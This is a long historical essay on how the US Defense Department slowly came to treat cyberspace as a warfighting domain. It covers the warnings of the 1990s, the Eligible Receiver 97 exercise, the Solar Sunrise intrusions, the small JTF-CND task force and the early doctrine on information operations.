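# The slow recognition of cyberspace as a warfighting domain

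## What a warfighting domain is, and how recognition unfolded

A warfighting domain is an area in which a military expects to fight and for which it organizes, trains and equips forces. The US military counts five: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Cyberspace, meaning computer networks and the equipment that runs on them, joined the list late and in stages. In June 1997, an exercise called Eligible Receiver showed that a small team from the National Security Agency could break into the Pentagon's networks. In June 2009, the Secretary of Defense ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, the headquarters that directs American military operations in cyberspace. *Defending a New Domain*, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn (2010), reports that by 2010 the Defense Department depended on 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices, which more than 90,000 people worked full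 time to maintain.

### A word without a definition

For two decades the Defense Department used "domain" in this sense without defining it. In *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain*, published in The Strategy Bridge, Michael Kreuzer, an Air Force officer who teaches at Air University, traces the usage to *Joint Vision 2020*, a planning document of June 2000. Earlier planners had written of "dimensions". The fifth domain on the 2000 list was "information", which later writers recast as cyberspace, according to another essay in The Strategy Bridge. Donnelly and Farley (2018) found the word "domain" but no definition of it in Joint Publication 3-0, the main manual on how the services fight together. NATO also used the term without defining it, according to Allen's *Qualifying the Information Sphere as a Domain*.

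The way people use the word "domain" clarifies its meaning more than the manuals do. *Cyberspace Domain*, a 2008 research project at the Army War College, gives about the best short definition: domains are where "the military provides doctrine, training, and the necessities for war." On that reading, a domain is a place for which the military must write manuals, run schools and buy equipment.

Cyberspace fits the first half of that description badly. The official definitions of the other four domains rest on somewhat arbitrary physical boundaries. Land stops at the high-water mark, for example, and space starts where the atmosphere no longer has much effect on flying objects. The official definition of cyberspace is a list of technology, including the Internet, telecommunications networks and the processors embedded in other machines. Kreuzer concludes that the label takes an analogy too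 far. He would group cyber operations with special operations, as a specialty that draws people from every service and works across the four physical domains. Daniel Kuehl had earlier argued the opposite in *From Cyberspace to Cyberpower*. He wrote that needing computers to use cyberspace is no different from needing ships to use the sea or aircraft to use the air, and that the electromagnetic spectrum that carries the data is as natural as the ocean. Kuehl is right that other domains also require technology, but Kreuzer's objection still holds, because engineers can add to cyberspace or rebuild it in ways they can't with the sea.

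The argument over whether to call cyberspace a domain has lasted because the label affects money and rank. The Army exists to fight on land, the Navy at sea and the Air Force in the air, and officers in each have traditionally risen by commanding its troops, ships or aircraft. A specialty outside those careers has fewer generals to argue for its budget. Kreuzer, who wants the label withdrawn, acknowledges that domains have historically been the Defense Department's most important category, and that officials pushed to make cyber one so that it would get priority in budgets and procurement.

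Lynn described the same effect with approval. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs Live* in September 2010, he explained that treating cyberspace as a domain meant "we need training, we need doctrine, we need organizations", and that this reasoning had led the department to create a command. In its strategy for cyberspace, the Department of Defense (2011) likewise called the label "a critical organizing concept". But Lynn was promoting the new command at the time, and his account is hard to square with the Joint Chiefs of Staff having used the word in 2004, five years before anyone ordered a command. The label may have helped, but it clearly was not the only cause.

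### Who does what

The services recruit, train and equip forces. They are the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Coast Guard (which normally sits outside the Defense Department) and, since 2019, the Space Force. The combatant commands, rather than the services, usually run wars. These are joint headquarters that use forces from several services and report to the Secretary of Defense. Some cover a region, such as Central Command in the Middle East. Others cover a function, such as Strategic Command, which is best known for nuclear weapons and took over the military's small network warfare staff in 2002. Cyber Command began as a sub-unified command under Strategic Command, meaning a joint headquarters subordinate to a combatant command.

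The Joint Chiefs of Staff are a chairman, a vice chairman and the heads of the services. They advise the president and the Secretary of Defense but command no forces. The Joint Staff works for the chairman and manages joint doctrine, the manuals on how officers from different services should operate together.

Three more organizations had a stake in networks before Cyber Command existed. Two belong to the Defense Department. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified US systems, and it had most of the people who knew how to break into a computer. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the department's shared networks. The third, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is civilian, and since 2003 it has been responsible for helping to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids. In 2010,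 Lynn described DHS as having the lead in protecting the ".gov" and ".com" parts of the Internet, while the military looked after ".mil".

US law also separates military operations from intelligence activities, which officials call Title 10 and Title 50 after parts of the legal code. The two have different approval procedures, and different committees in Congress oversee them. The distinction is usually easy to apply to tanks and spies, but it is harder to apply in a network, where the same break-in can serve either purpose. Once an operator has gained access to a foreign computer, copying its files is espionage, which the military calls computer network exploitation and which commonly falls under Title 50. Disabling the computer is computer network attack, which falls under Title 10 when done in a military operation. The shorthand is loose, since the NSA is itself part of the Defense Department.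 One practical answer was the dual hat, under which a single officer heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The Department of Defense defended it in 2011 partly as a way to use both organizations' authorities.

### Four steps and several answers

Recognition came in four separate steps, so there is no single answer to how long it took. Leaders accepted the warning, the military named cyberspace a domain in its doctrine, the department created a command, and forces and money followed. The main dates below come mostly from U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* and Michael Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*.

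| Date | Event | Step | Time since June 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | Eligible Receiver exercise | Starting point | – |
| December 1998 | Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense (JTF-CND), the first joint military organization for defending networks | Warning | 1½ years |
| 2004 | National Military Strategy lists cyberspace among the domains | Doctrine | about 7 years |
| May 2008 | Deputy Secretary of Defense issues an official definition | Doctrine | 10 years 11 months |
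| June 2009 | Secretary of Defense Robert Gates orders the creation of Cyber Command | Command | 12 years |
| May 2010 | Cyber Command begins initial operation | Command | 12 years 11 months |
| October 2010 | Cyber Command reaches full operation | Command | 13 years 4 months |
| July 2011 | Defense Department publishes its cyber strategy | Doctrine | 14 years 1 month |
| Late 2012 | Department approves a standing force of 133 teams | Forces | about 15½ years |
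| May 2018 | Cyber Command becomes a full combatant command | Command | 20 years 11 months |
| Mid-2018 | All 133 teams have reached full operation | Forces | about 21 years |

Acceptance of the warning is the hardest step to date because it was a change in what people believed. Eighteen months after the exercise is a reasonable estimate, because officials had by then set up JTF-CND, a new joint organization, and they seldom do that against a threat they disbelieve. An earlier date is possible, since U.S. Cyber Command records that defense leaders publicly acknowledged the weakness of military networks by 1995, two years before the exercise. A later date is possible too, since Warner finds a "rough consensus" only in the early 2000s that the military had to operate in cyberspace continuously and at scale. In October 2003 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld approved a classified plan to "fight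 the net" as if it were a weapons system. The idea that keeping intruders out is a form of combat was harder to accept than the idea that they can get in, and it took perhaps six years from the exercise.

Twelve years passed before the command was ordered, and almost thirteen before it opened. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009), Gates set October 2009 as the deadline for initial operation. The start slipped to May 2010 because of the confirmation process for the command's first commander, General Keith Alexander, as General Kevin Chilton explained to Gates in U.S. Strategic Command's *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command (USCYBERCOM)* (2010).

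In that memo, dated 21 September 2010, Chilton, who headed Strategic Command, advised Gates not to declare Cyber Command fully operational on 1 October. The headquarters staff was ready, but Alexander lacked some of the legal authority the command's missions required, and there were too few cyber forces for three of its six missions, including offensive operations. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *2010* calendar, the command nonetheless reached full operation on 31 October. "Full operation" in 2010 therefore describes a headquarters more than a fighting force. By Warner's figures, the two organizations that merged into the command brought just over 500 positions, while the headquarters alone was projected to need more than 900 by 2012. Approval for 133 teams, with 6,187 positions, came two years after the declaration, and the teams did not reach full operation until 2018.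 Measured by forces, recognition took nearly twice as long as the familiar twelve years.

Writers disagree most about when doctrine recognized cyberspace as a domain, dating it to 2004, 2005, 2008, 2010 or 2011. Something relevant did happen in each of those years.

The official histories favor 2004 as the date of recognition, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The National Military Strategy of the United States of America* (2004) listed cyberspace as a domain alongside air, land, sea and space. The listing had little effect on other military documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations* (2006) acknowledged that the manual on joint operations still recognized only four domains, plus an "information environment", and that the official dictionary still called cyberspace a "notional environment". It included a working definition for its own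 use.

The Air Force added cyberspace to its mission statement in December 2005. "Cyberspace is a warfighting domain," Lani Kass, director of the Air Force chief's cyberspace task force, declared in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in the Third Domain*. This was the view of one service and did not bind anyone else.

In May 2008 Deputy Secretary of Defense Gordon England signed a memo that defined cyberspace for the whole department as "a global domain within the information environment". Kuehl notes that the memo replaced the 2006 definition and would apply "until further notice". In the Army War College project of the same year, an officer was still pleading for "clear consensus" that a cyberspace domain was needed at all.

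In 2010 and 2011 the Pentagon gave inconsistent accounts of whether it had formally recognized cyberspace as a domain. Lynn wrote in the September/October 2010 issue of *Foreign Affairs* that it "has formally recognized cyberspace as a new domain of warfare". In October, *Lynn: cyberspace is new domain of warfare* (Pellerin, 2010), a report from the department's press service, described the department as only "ready to add" cyberspace to the list. In February 2011, Enterprise Networking Planet's *Pentagon Calls Cyberspace a New Domain for Warfare* (2011) reported that formal recognition would come in a strategy Lynn was still finishing. That strategy, published in July, committed the department to treating cyberspace as a domain for which it would "organize, train, and equip". Kreuzer wrote in 2021 that the military had defined cyberspace this way "for ten years", evidently counting from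 the strategy's publication.

If one date must mark when doctrine recognized cyberspace as a domain, May 2008 is the best choice. England's definition applied across the department, unlike the 2006 wording, and it specified what cyberspace was, which the Joint Chiefs had not done in 2004. The 2011 strategy matters because it tied the domain label to the services' routine work of raising forces.

Whether any of this was slow depends partly on when one thinks it should have happened. Warner remarks that the 2004 listing might look "rather premature" from 2021, though it followed almost two decades of debate. That is a fair caution against judging the choice of word in hindsight, but it is less persuasive about the organization. The department had its demonstration in June 1997 and a task force by the end of 1998, then took another ten and a half years to order a single command for attack and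 defense. Officials in those years had to contend with the wording of doctrine, the low standing of network defense, secrecy about offensive tools, rivalry among the services and competition with civilian agencies. How much of the delay did each obstacle cause?

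## The warnings of the 1990s and the first joint task force

Between 1994 and 1996, a government commission, a research institute, congressional auditors and the Pentagon's own scientific advisers all told defense leaders that intruders could get into their networks. Most of them also recommended putting someone in charge of the problem. The Defense Department did so only in December 1998, and then with a very small staff. A lack of warning explains little of this delay.

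### The written warnings

In 1994 the Joint Security Commission, which the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence had set up, called the security of information systems the major security challenge of the decade and possibly of the next century. The commission explained in a chapter titled *Information Systems Security* that more than 95 percent of defense and intelligence voice and data traffic ran over the public telephone system, which the military did not own or control. An enemy could therefore do serious harm by attacking the telephone system instead of military computers.

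The commission's evidence was weaker than its claim. Administrators of one government system had detected more than 4,000 hacker attacks in three months, but that count included mere attempts to crack passwords. The commissioners illustrated the loss of the telephone network with a nine-hour failure at AT&T in 1990, when a faulty system, not an attack, caused about 70 million of 138 million calls to be rejected. One high-level official predicted to the commission that the problem would remain poorly appreciated until there was a catastrophe.

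*Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a tabletop exercise that RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, ran six times between January and June 1995. Senior officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary conflict, set around the year 2000, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and the fighting spread to computer networks in the United States. The players reached no consensus on how grave the threat was. Some hoped that networks under constant attack would develop defenses of their own, much as a body acquires immunity. They widely agreed, however, that the government needed a single leader on the issue, based in the Executive Office of the President. An exercise like this is good evidence that officials have no plan, but because it doesn't test networks, it is poor evidence about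 whether Iran could have carried out the attacks in the script.

*Information Security* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the Defense Department might have suffered 250,000 attacks in 1995. The estimate relied on tests by DISA, which had attacked the department's own computers 38,000 times since 1992. About 65 percent of those attacks succeeded. The targets detected 988 of the successful attacks and reported 267. GAO concluded from this that only about one attack in 150 was detected and reported. Military installations had officially reported 559 attacks in 1995, so the true number had to be much larger.

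That reasoning is sound but incomplete, and the estimate of 250,000 is uncertain. Multiplying 559 by 150 gives about 84,000, so the higher figure must depend on some further assumption. The 559 incidents are also less alarming than they look, because *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Information Warfare-Defense* (Andrews, 1996) classifies 310 of them as virus incidents and only 210 as intrusions.

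GAO's case studies were stronger evidence than its estimate. In March and April 1994, a British hacker and an accomplice broke into Rome Laboratory, the Air Force's main research center for command and control, more than 150 times. They controlled its support systems for several days and copied research on the orders that assign pilots their targets. The Air Force did not notice the break-ins for at least three days, and its investigators wrote that they had "only the intruders to thank" for the lack of lasting damage. The accomplice had still not been identified when GAO reported two years later.

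Duane Andrews chaired a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. In November 1996 he pointed out that the board was making similar recommendations for the third year in a row. The task force called for more than 50 actions, at a cost of about $3 billion over five years. The first was to name one accountable official. To support its case, the task force had results from the previous year, when DISA tried to break into 26,170 unclassified computers and found that it could penetrate 86 percent of them by exploiting the trust between machines on a shared network. Administrators and users failed to notice 98 percent of the break-ins.

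But the same experts doubted that a national catastrophe was likely, and they rejected press claims that a few individuals could easily cripple the country. They wrote that breaking into a poorly configured computer is easy, but that causing war-ending damage at a chosen time and place requires detailed intelligence about hundreds or thousands of different systems. American specialists could not predict how a failure in their own telephone network would spread to other systems, and a foreign planner would know even less. The task force therefore rated the risk of a truly disruptive attack on the United States as low for about the next decade.

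By the end of 1996, the Pentagon had good evidence that intruders could enter its unclassified systems and go unnoticed. Its own advisers had pointed out that it had little evidence that anyone could use such access to cripple the country.

### Eligible Receiver 97

Percentages had persuaded few senior officers. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director and a longtime campaigner on the issue, proposed a real attack on the Defense Department's networks as part of Eligible Receiver, a series of no-notice exercises run by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports in *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, that Minihan needed a year to get permission. Government lawyers wanted to be sure that the NSA could legally hack into military computers. They agreed on the condition that the attackers use no secret equipment, only what anyone could buy or download.

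The exercise began on 9 June 1997. A red team of about 25 people from the NSA played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, who wanted to force the United States to change its policies toward those countries. Only one of the scenario's three parts involved breaking into anything.

The attack on civilian infrastructure took place only on paper, in a scenario where hackers cut power and overloaded the 911 emergency lines in eight American cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. According to a later Joint Chiefs briefing, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the planners started from weaknesses they had assessed in actual systems, and the attackers could get all the knowledge they needed from public sources. This makes the scenario plausible, but nobody tested it by trying to turn off a power station, and retellings in which the NSA "took down the grid" are wrong.

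The physical attacks were also role-play, and the public did not learn of them for two decades. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes them using newly declassified documents. Players acting as North Korean special forces and Iranians hijacked a ship called the *National Pride*. Other attackers struck satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii and took four civilians hostage. The staff responding to the exercise thus faced a terrorist campaign and a possible surprise attack by North Korea while their communications were failing.

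The intrusions into military networks were real. The red team's priority targets were the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war, the Defense Logistics Agency, and the commands responsible for the Pacific, space, transportation and special operations. The team got into the command center's network on the first day. According to Kaplan, many computers had no password, and others had "password" or "12345". Team members searched the trash for more passwords. When they could not get into the server of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, he writes, one of them telephoned the office, pretended to be from the Pentagon's computer support staff, and got the password from the person who answered.

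On most machines the team left only a harmless marker to prove it had been there. On others it altered messages, sent false ones, deleted files and erased hard drives. The red team intercepted an email in which one officer, who did not know about the exercise, told his commander that he no longer trusted his command and control.

The planners had set aside two weeks for the exercise, with two more in reserve, but stopped it after four days. The attackers believed they had used about 30 percent of what they had prepared. The defenders performed worse than the passwords suggest. The red team's targeting officer thought that the intrusion-detection software had worked well, but its reports reached the people who needed them two weeks late, after the exercise had ended. Kaplan found only one person in the department who responded effectively, a technical officer with a Marine unit in the Pacific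 who saw his server behaving oddly and unplugged it from the network.

Eligible Receiver had limits as an experiment. The attack lasted four days, but by Kaplan's account the team had already spent three and a half months choosing targets and studying the networks. John Campbell, the Air Force general who led the follow-up, put the reconnaissance at about six months at an event transcribed in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012). The team didn't have to worry about retaliation, and it had colleagues inside the Pentagon and at a Pacific Command site to go through the trash, which a foreign government would find harder to arrange.

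The defenders were still at fault, because an enemy could also spend six months preparing, and no amount of preparation by the attacker excuses a password of "12345". While moving through the networks, the red team also came across real intruders who were not part of the exercise, breaking in from Internet addresses in France. Kaplan calls them foreign spies. That may be right, but an address shows only the last computer an intruder passed through.

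### Who was in charge?

The department responded quickly at first. Slides titled *Eligible Receiver 97-1* record that by early July 1997 the NSA had given DISA about 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities, and technicians had begun visiting the commands that the red team had attacked. The slides also show that the Joint Staff was still deciding who should be responsible for the larger repairs.

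That took another year and a half. Campbell, a fighter pilot, ran the Joint Staff's new division for information operations. When his group briefed Peter Pace, the Joint Staff's director of operations, it became obvious that the recommendations were for organizations across the department, none of which could carry out the whole list. Pace ended the meeting early and sent the briefers away to decide who should lead. By November 1997 the services' operations deputies, the senior officers who settle joint business below the level of the chiefs, were considering whether to enlarge a small response cell on the Joint Staff or give the job to an existing command or an agency such as DISA or the NSA.

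The services objected to anyone from outside directing their networks, and they flatly rejected having an agency do it. Campbell recalled that none of them wanted to give up control, or even to let others see what was happening on their systems. He and his colleagues concluded that only a new military task force, with a commander and a place in the chain of command, could give the services orders.

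A real intrusion then added some urgency. On 3 February 1998, Air Force monitors noticed that someone had broken into a computer at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise, after Solaris, the operating system involved. At one site after another, the intruders checked whether a server had a particular, well-known flaw, used it to get in, installed a program to collect data such as passwords, and came back later for the data.

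The attack frightened people because the United States was preparing for possible military action in the Persian Gulf, and the military's transportation, finance and medical systems all depended on the unclassified network under attack. Investigators traced the intrusions through computers at Harvard, in Texas and in the United Arab Emirates, but could not tell where they started. The Joint Chiefs' briefing lists a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case and ordinary hackers as the most likely explanation. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. Three weeks later, Israeli police arrested a young man who called himself "the Analyzer" and who may have coached them.

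People have drawn opposite lessons from this case. The officials involved were alarmed that two teenagers with moderately sophisticated tools could look like a hostile state for more than three weeks. But the boys damaged no systems or data, and the case shows just as well how readily the Pentagon could imagine an enemy where there was none.

At some point in these months, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre asked a room of about 30 people who was in charge. Nobody answered until Campbell either raised his hand or, as he remembered it, jumped because somebody had poked him. Kaplan places the scene at Campbell's briefing on Eligible Receiver in 1997, while other accounts put it after the discovery of Solar Sunrise. Campbell's memory is not much help in settling the date, because 14 years later he also credited Hamre with approving the red team's reconnaissance, although Hamre became deputy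 secretary only after the exercise. Whichever date is right, the operations deputies had been considering their options since November 1997, so Solar Sunrise sped up a decision that was already under way.

By May 1998, there were two proposed locations for the task force. The operations deputies preferred San Antonio, where it would join an existing joint center for attacking and protecting command systems and be close to the Air Force's specialists. Lieutenant General David Kelley, DISA's director, offered space in Washington beside the center where his agency already monitored the department's networks. The Joint Chiefs overruled their deputies and chose DISA.

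The National Security Archive (2019), a research group at George Washington University, uses the planning papers to document further complaints from the Navy. The draft plan included a scale of alert levels for networks, modeled on the one for nuclear readiness. Once a unit reached a certain level, the task force would automatically gain authority over that unit's systems. The Navy's objection to this had some merit, since a fleet under attack might not want a distant headquarters rearranging its communications. The draft charter also gave both top jobs to Air Force officers, and the Navy proposed that they go to different services.

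### A small task force with a narrow job

The charter of December 1998 made JTF-CND responsible for "coordinating and directing" the defense of all the department's computer systems and networks. The department then had more than two million computers. The plans gave the task force 19 posts, ten in operations, five in intelligence and four in communications. Campbell, its first commander, recalled 23 posts besides his own. He was also DISA's vice director, so he could borrow the agency's technicians. When Major General James Bryan took over in June 2000, he asked "Is this it?" as he looked at the group assembled in DISA's parking lot.

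The task force was small and had little authority. Campbell had wanted operational control of the units that each service assigned to network defense, but he got tactical control, a much weaker form of command that in his view depended on "the consent of the governed". Bryan found that he had no real authority over his nominal subordinates. When he invited them to a first meeting, three people came from the Army and two from the Air Force, and he had to talk the Navy into sending anyone. They agreed to follow his directives voluntarily because the Pentagon's normal approval process was too slow for an intrusion that might unfold in hours.

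The most important restriction kept the task force out of prevention. DISA and the Joint Staff's communications directorate wanted it to look for weaknesses and test defenses before intruders arrived, but the services strongly resisted and planners left that work out. The task force would respond to attackers, while DISA and the services' communications staffs remained responsible for passwords and software patches. This decision was strange given the evidence, since the red team had got in through bad passwords and known weaknesses, and the California teenagers through a well-known flaw. A task force with this mandate might have spotted both sooner, but it would not have been responsible for making sure that someone had fixed the servers beforehand.

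Within months the task force had published a common vocabulary, so that an Army report of a serious intrusion meant the same as a Navy one. Bryan claimed that in 2001 it limited the effect of Code Red, a fast-spreading malicious program, on military networks within a couple of hours. He was describing his own command, but the claim is plausible, because a central office that can tell everyone what to block is most useful against fast-spreading threats. The department's position against a capable government had hardly improved. The Defense Science Board's *Defensive Information Operations* (2001) found that the department could not defend itself from an information attack by a sophisticated state.

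### An "electronic Pearl Harbor"

Many advocates of stronger defenses warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would leave the country unable to function or fight. George Smith disputed this in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor? Not Likely*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998. He observed that the media were full of frightening stories about hacked military websites, while nationwide blackouts and looted treasuries remained hypothetical. The magazine called the government's evidence of vulnerability "shaky at best".

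The evidence that a catastrophe was likely was indeed shaky. The telephone failure of 1990 was an accident, the figure of 250,000 attacks was an extrapolation, the blackouts in Eligible Receiver took place only on paper, and the intruders in Solar Sunrise were high school students. Most of Eligible Receiver's results were also secret, and outsiders could hardly be expected to take them on trust. But there was solid evidence that intruders could get into military computers, because DISA had been demonstrating it thousands of times a year.

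The New Republic's *Screen Saver*, from around 2000, raises a different objection, that the comparison with 1941 is misleading because American power is no longer so concentrated in any one place. Andrews's task force had similarly written that the variety of American systems gave some protection. But it had also heard a briefing in which analysts identified single points of failure in the telephone, power and transportation systems serving a key port. An attacker would not need to cripple the whole country to delay a deployment.

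Events since then have supported the skeptics' doubts about a catastrophic attack and the advocates' warnings about intrusion. Spying through networks became routine and enormous in scale. Moonlight Maze, a long theft of military research that investigators traced to Russia, was under way while the Pentagon argued about where to put its task force. In 2015 the government disclosed that intruders had copied background-check records on 21.5 million people. Criminals have also caused disruption, most visibly in 2021, when an extortion attack led the operator of a major fuel pipeline to shut it down for several days. But by late 2026 no adversary had crippled the United States by surprise through its networks. The Defense Science Board's estimate of a low risk for about ten years had proved correct, and more than another decade had passed without such an attack.

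The lack of a catastrophic attack is weaker evidence for the skeptics than it appears. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies described a Chinese campaign to gain footholds in US critical infrastructure for use in a crisis or a war. A government with such access has good reason to save it, and the United States has not fought a war against a country that has it. But in the late 1990s, the advocates had tied a claim they could prove, that intruders could get in, to a claim they could not prove, that a catastrophic attack would follow. This allowed officials who would reorganize the department only after a catastrophe to keep waiting.

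## How doctrine folded computer attack and defense into information operations

Six months before Eligible Receiver, the Defense Department classified breaking into an enemy's computers as part of information operations, a category that also included propaganda leaflets, radio jamming and decoys. Computer attack and defense stayed in that category, at least on paper, until 2012, three years after Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command.

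The classification mattered because directives and doctrine together determine which staff plans a military activity, who trains for it and which budget pays for it. Directives from the Secretary of Defense's office assign responsibilities, and doctrine manuals explain how to carry them out. If a manual treats a new weapon as a kind of artillery, artillery officers plan its use, the artillery school teaches it, and it competes with howitzers for funding. Officers can still use a weapon that fits no category, but they have to argue for it each time.

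### Five elements and no computers

Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Atwood issued the first of these texts, a top secret directive on information warfare, in December 1992. Nextgov's *Pentagon 1992 Memo Detailed Information Warfare Strategy* (2014) quotes declassified passages in which Atwood called for forces that could gain "a distinct information advantage" and for ways to corrupt enemy systems "whenever practical and cost effective". The article concludes that the Pentagon favored attack over defense from the start.

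Atwood's directive contained little or nothing about computer networks. Its main tool was command-and-control warfare, which meant cutting enemy commanders off from their forces. This had five elements: operations security (hiding one's own plans), military deception, psychological operations, electronic warfare and physical destruction. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Information Warfare/Information Operations Study* (1995) observed that the military had practiced all five for years. The new idea was to coordinate them, and in March 1993 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs gave commanders more specific guidance on how to do so. An officer who wanted to break into an enemy computer would have had to present it as an unusual form of electronic warfare or physical destruction.

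Even so, the directive was ahead of the services' own manuals. The forty-page glossary in the Air Force's basic doctrine, published in March 1992, had no entry for "information warfare," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Warfare in the Information Age* (1996).

The Air Land Sea Application Center, a joint office that works on doctrine for all the services, reported that by the end of 1995 one Joint Staff office, J-38, ran all offensive information warfare programs and another, J6K, ran all the defensive ones. In the Joint Staff's numbering, 3 stands for operations and 6 for communications, so the staff who planned battles handled attack, while the staff who looked after telephones and computers handled defense.

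### A realm like air, or a Picasso painting?

The services disagreed about whether any of this was new. The Air Force was the most enthusiastic. In 1995 Major Andrew Weaver wrote its *Cornerstones of Information Warfare*, which appeared with a preface signed by the service's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. Weaver starts by distinguishing indirect from direct ways of changing what an enemy knows. To make an enemy believe in a wing of combat aircraft that doesn't exist, an attacker can build fake runways and hope that the enemy's reconnaissance finds them and his analysts are fooled. The attacker can also enter the imaginary wing straight into the enemy's database, which doesn't depend on the enemy seeing or interpreting anything.

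Weaver added a sixth element, which he called "information attack," to the five traditional ones. He wrote that bombing a telephone exchange and destroying its software were both information warfare, but only destroying the software was information attack. In another of his examples, an air force that wants to stop supplies from reaching the front could leave the bridges standing and alter the enemy planners' records to list them as destroyed.

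Weaver then argued that information is a realm, like land, sea, air and space. Air existed before the Wright brothers, but armed forces could not operate in it on any scale until they had the technology. In his view, computers had done the same for information. The analogy is clever but incomplete, because controlling the air means keeping enemy aircraft out of a sky that both sides can enter, whereas most of an enemy's data sits in machines that the enemy owns and can disconnect. Weaver drew a modest organizational conclusion from the analogy. He wrote that information warfare cut across all the Air Force's missions and that each service should choose its own means, so he was not asking the department to put anyone in charge of the new realm.

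Lieutenant Commander Robert Gourley, a naval intelligence officer, thought this kind of language was becoming excessive. In a September 1997 essay, which he republished in CTOvision's *The Devil is in the Details* (2010), he wrote that one can no more fight in cyberspace than walk inside a Picasso painting. Behind the screen is a machine that moves energy around according to the laws of physics. He was almost as critical of the "five pillars" that briefers used to illustrate command-and-control warfare, because pillars stand apart from each other. He preferred the image of a rope, to which planners could add strands.

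Gourley wanted officers who heard a briefer claim that a virus could shut down an enemy's oil production to ask how the virus would get there and, if a spy was to deliver it, whether the spy was already in place. More important, he doubted that most staffs needed substantial reorganization to use the new methods. He wanted integration instead, and while still in the Navy he argued in an interview with AFCEA, an association of military communications and intelligence specialists, that computer attack and defense had to work together with psychological operations, troop movements and bombing to be powerful. In 2010 he admitted that he would like to take back a few things in his essay, and he welcomed the new Cyber Command.

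Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski valued networks as highly as anyone in the Air Force did, but for a different reason. He and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, argued for "network-centric warfare". They held that computer networks had made American companies more productive, and that the Navy could gain in the same way by planning around the links between ships, submarines and aircraft instead of around each one individually. In this view, networks made forces more effective but were not a place to fight. The argument gave the services a strong reason to buy networks, but relying on them also increased the damage an intruder could do. Cebrowski surely knew this, having set up the Joint Staff's office for defensive information warfare in 1994.

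The Army and the Marine Corps were less interested in theory. The Army preferred the term "information operations" to "information warfare" because armies handle information in peacetime too. The Marines concentrated on defense, including firewalls. They saw little use for offensive techniques that took a long time to prepare, because their missions usually came at short notice.

### The texts from 1996 to 2013

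The Department of Defense adopted the Army's term in *Information Operations* (1996), a directive dated 9 December that replaced Atwood's. It defined information operations as actions that affect an adversary's information and information systems while defending one's own. Computer network attack finally had an official definition, as operations to "disrupt, deny, degrade, or destroy" information in computers and networks, or the machines themselves. The directive covered protection separately, as "information assurance". That name was chosen partly to appeal to private companies. Captain William Gravell, who ran the Joint Staff's defensive office, had found that companies and their lawyers did not want to hear that they were engaged in "warfare".

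The directive divided the work among nine officials or groups of officials. The services would organize, train, equip and pay for forces, the chairman would write joint doctrine, and the NSA would provide intelligence and assess threats and vulnerabilities. An assistant secretary would oversee the work and require DISA to handle the protection of information. In practice, computer attack had become a recognized activity, but nobody was chiefly responsible for it. The directive mentioned military activities on land, at sea, in the air and in space, but did not mention a fifth domain.

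Warner attributes the decision to the Joint Chiefs and describes the result as a temporary grouping of highly specialized skills with "tangentially related missions". Doctrine had grouped computer attack with leaflet writing, but the NSA wanted it grouped with spying on and securing computers. In spring 1997, after the agency had received authority to develop techniques for computer network attack, staff members wrote in its internal magazine, *Cryptolog*, that attack was the "natural companion" of the agency's work in exploiting foreign systems and protecting American ones.

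Joint doctrine followed in October 1998, two months before JTF-CND began work. Under the new manual, computer network attack was a possible addition to the traditional tools, and commanders were to form a cell in which a representative of each specialty would help coordinate the plan. A computer specialist would therefore be one of several members. The Pentagon was detecting 80 to 100 computer incidents a day when it announced the manual the following March, according to *Joint Staff Releases Information Operations Doctrine* (Garamone, 1999).

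Rumsfeld's *Information Operations Roadmap* of October 2003 promoted computer network operations to one of five core capabilities, where they replaced physical destruction. It also included the instruction to "fight the net". Warner explains that Rumsfeld wanted commanders to run networks the way a crew handles a ship that has been hit, containing the damage and staying in action, so that a network under attack would lose functions gradually instead of collapsing.

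The idea of fighting the network as a weapons system fit poorly in a plan for information operations. The Roadmap also called for better psychological operations, which include activities such as leaflet campaigns that are not fought as weapons systems. The military was already starting to organize its computer forces separately from other information operations. In 2004 Rumsfeld assigned network defense to a task force under DISA's director and network attack to a separate headquarters under the NSA's director. Both reported to Strategic Command, and neither was responsible for psychological operations.

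For the next few years, official texts differed on whether computer attack was a tool for influencing enemy decisions or a way of controlling territory. The 2004 National Military Strategy listed cyberspace as a domain that the armed forces must be able to reach and operate in, which implied that it needed forces of its own. But the Department of Defense's *Information Operations* (2006), which replaced the 1996 directive in August of that year, kept computer network operations among the five core capabilities of information operations. Four months later, the Joint Chiefs' strategy for cyberspace operations treated computer operations as activity in a domain where the United States should seek superiority. Jordan Branch traces this change of vocabulary in *What's in a Name?* (2020).

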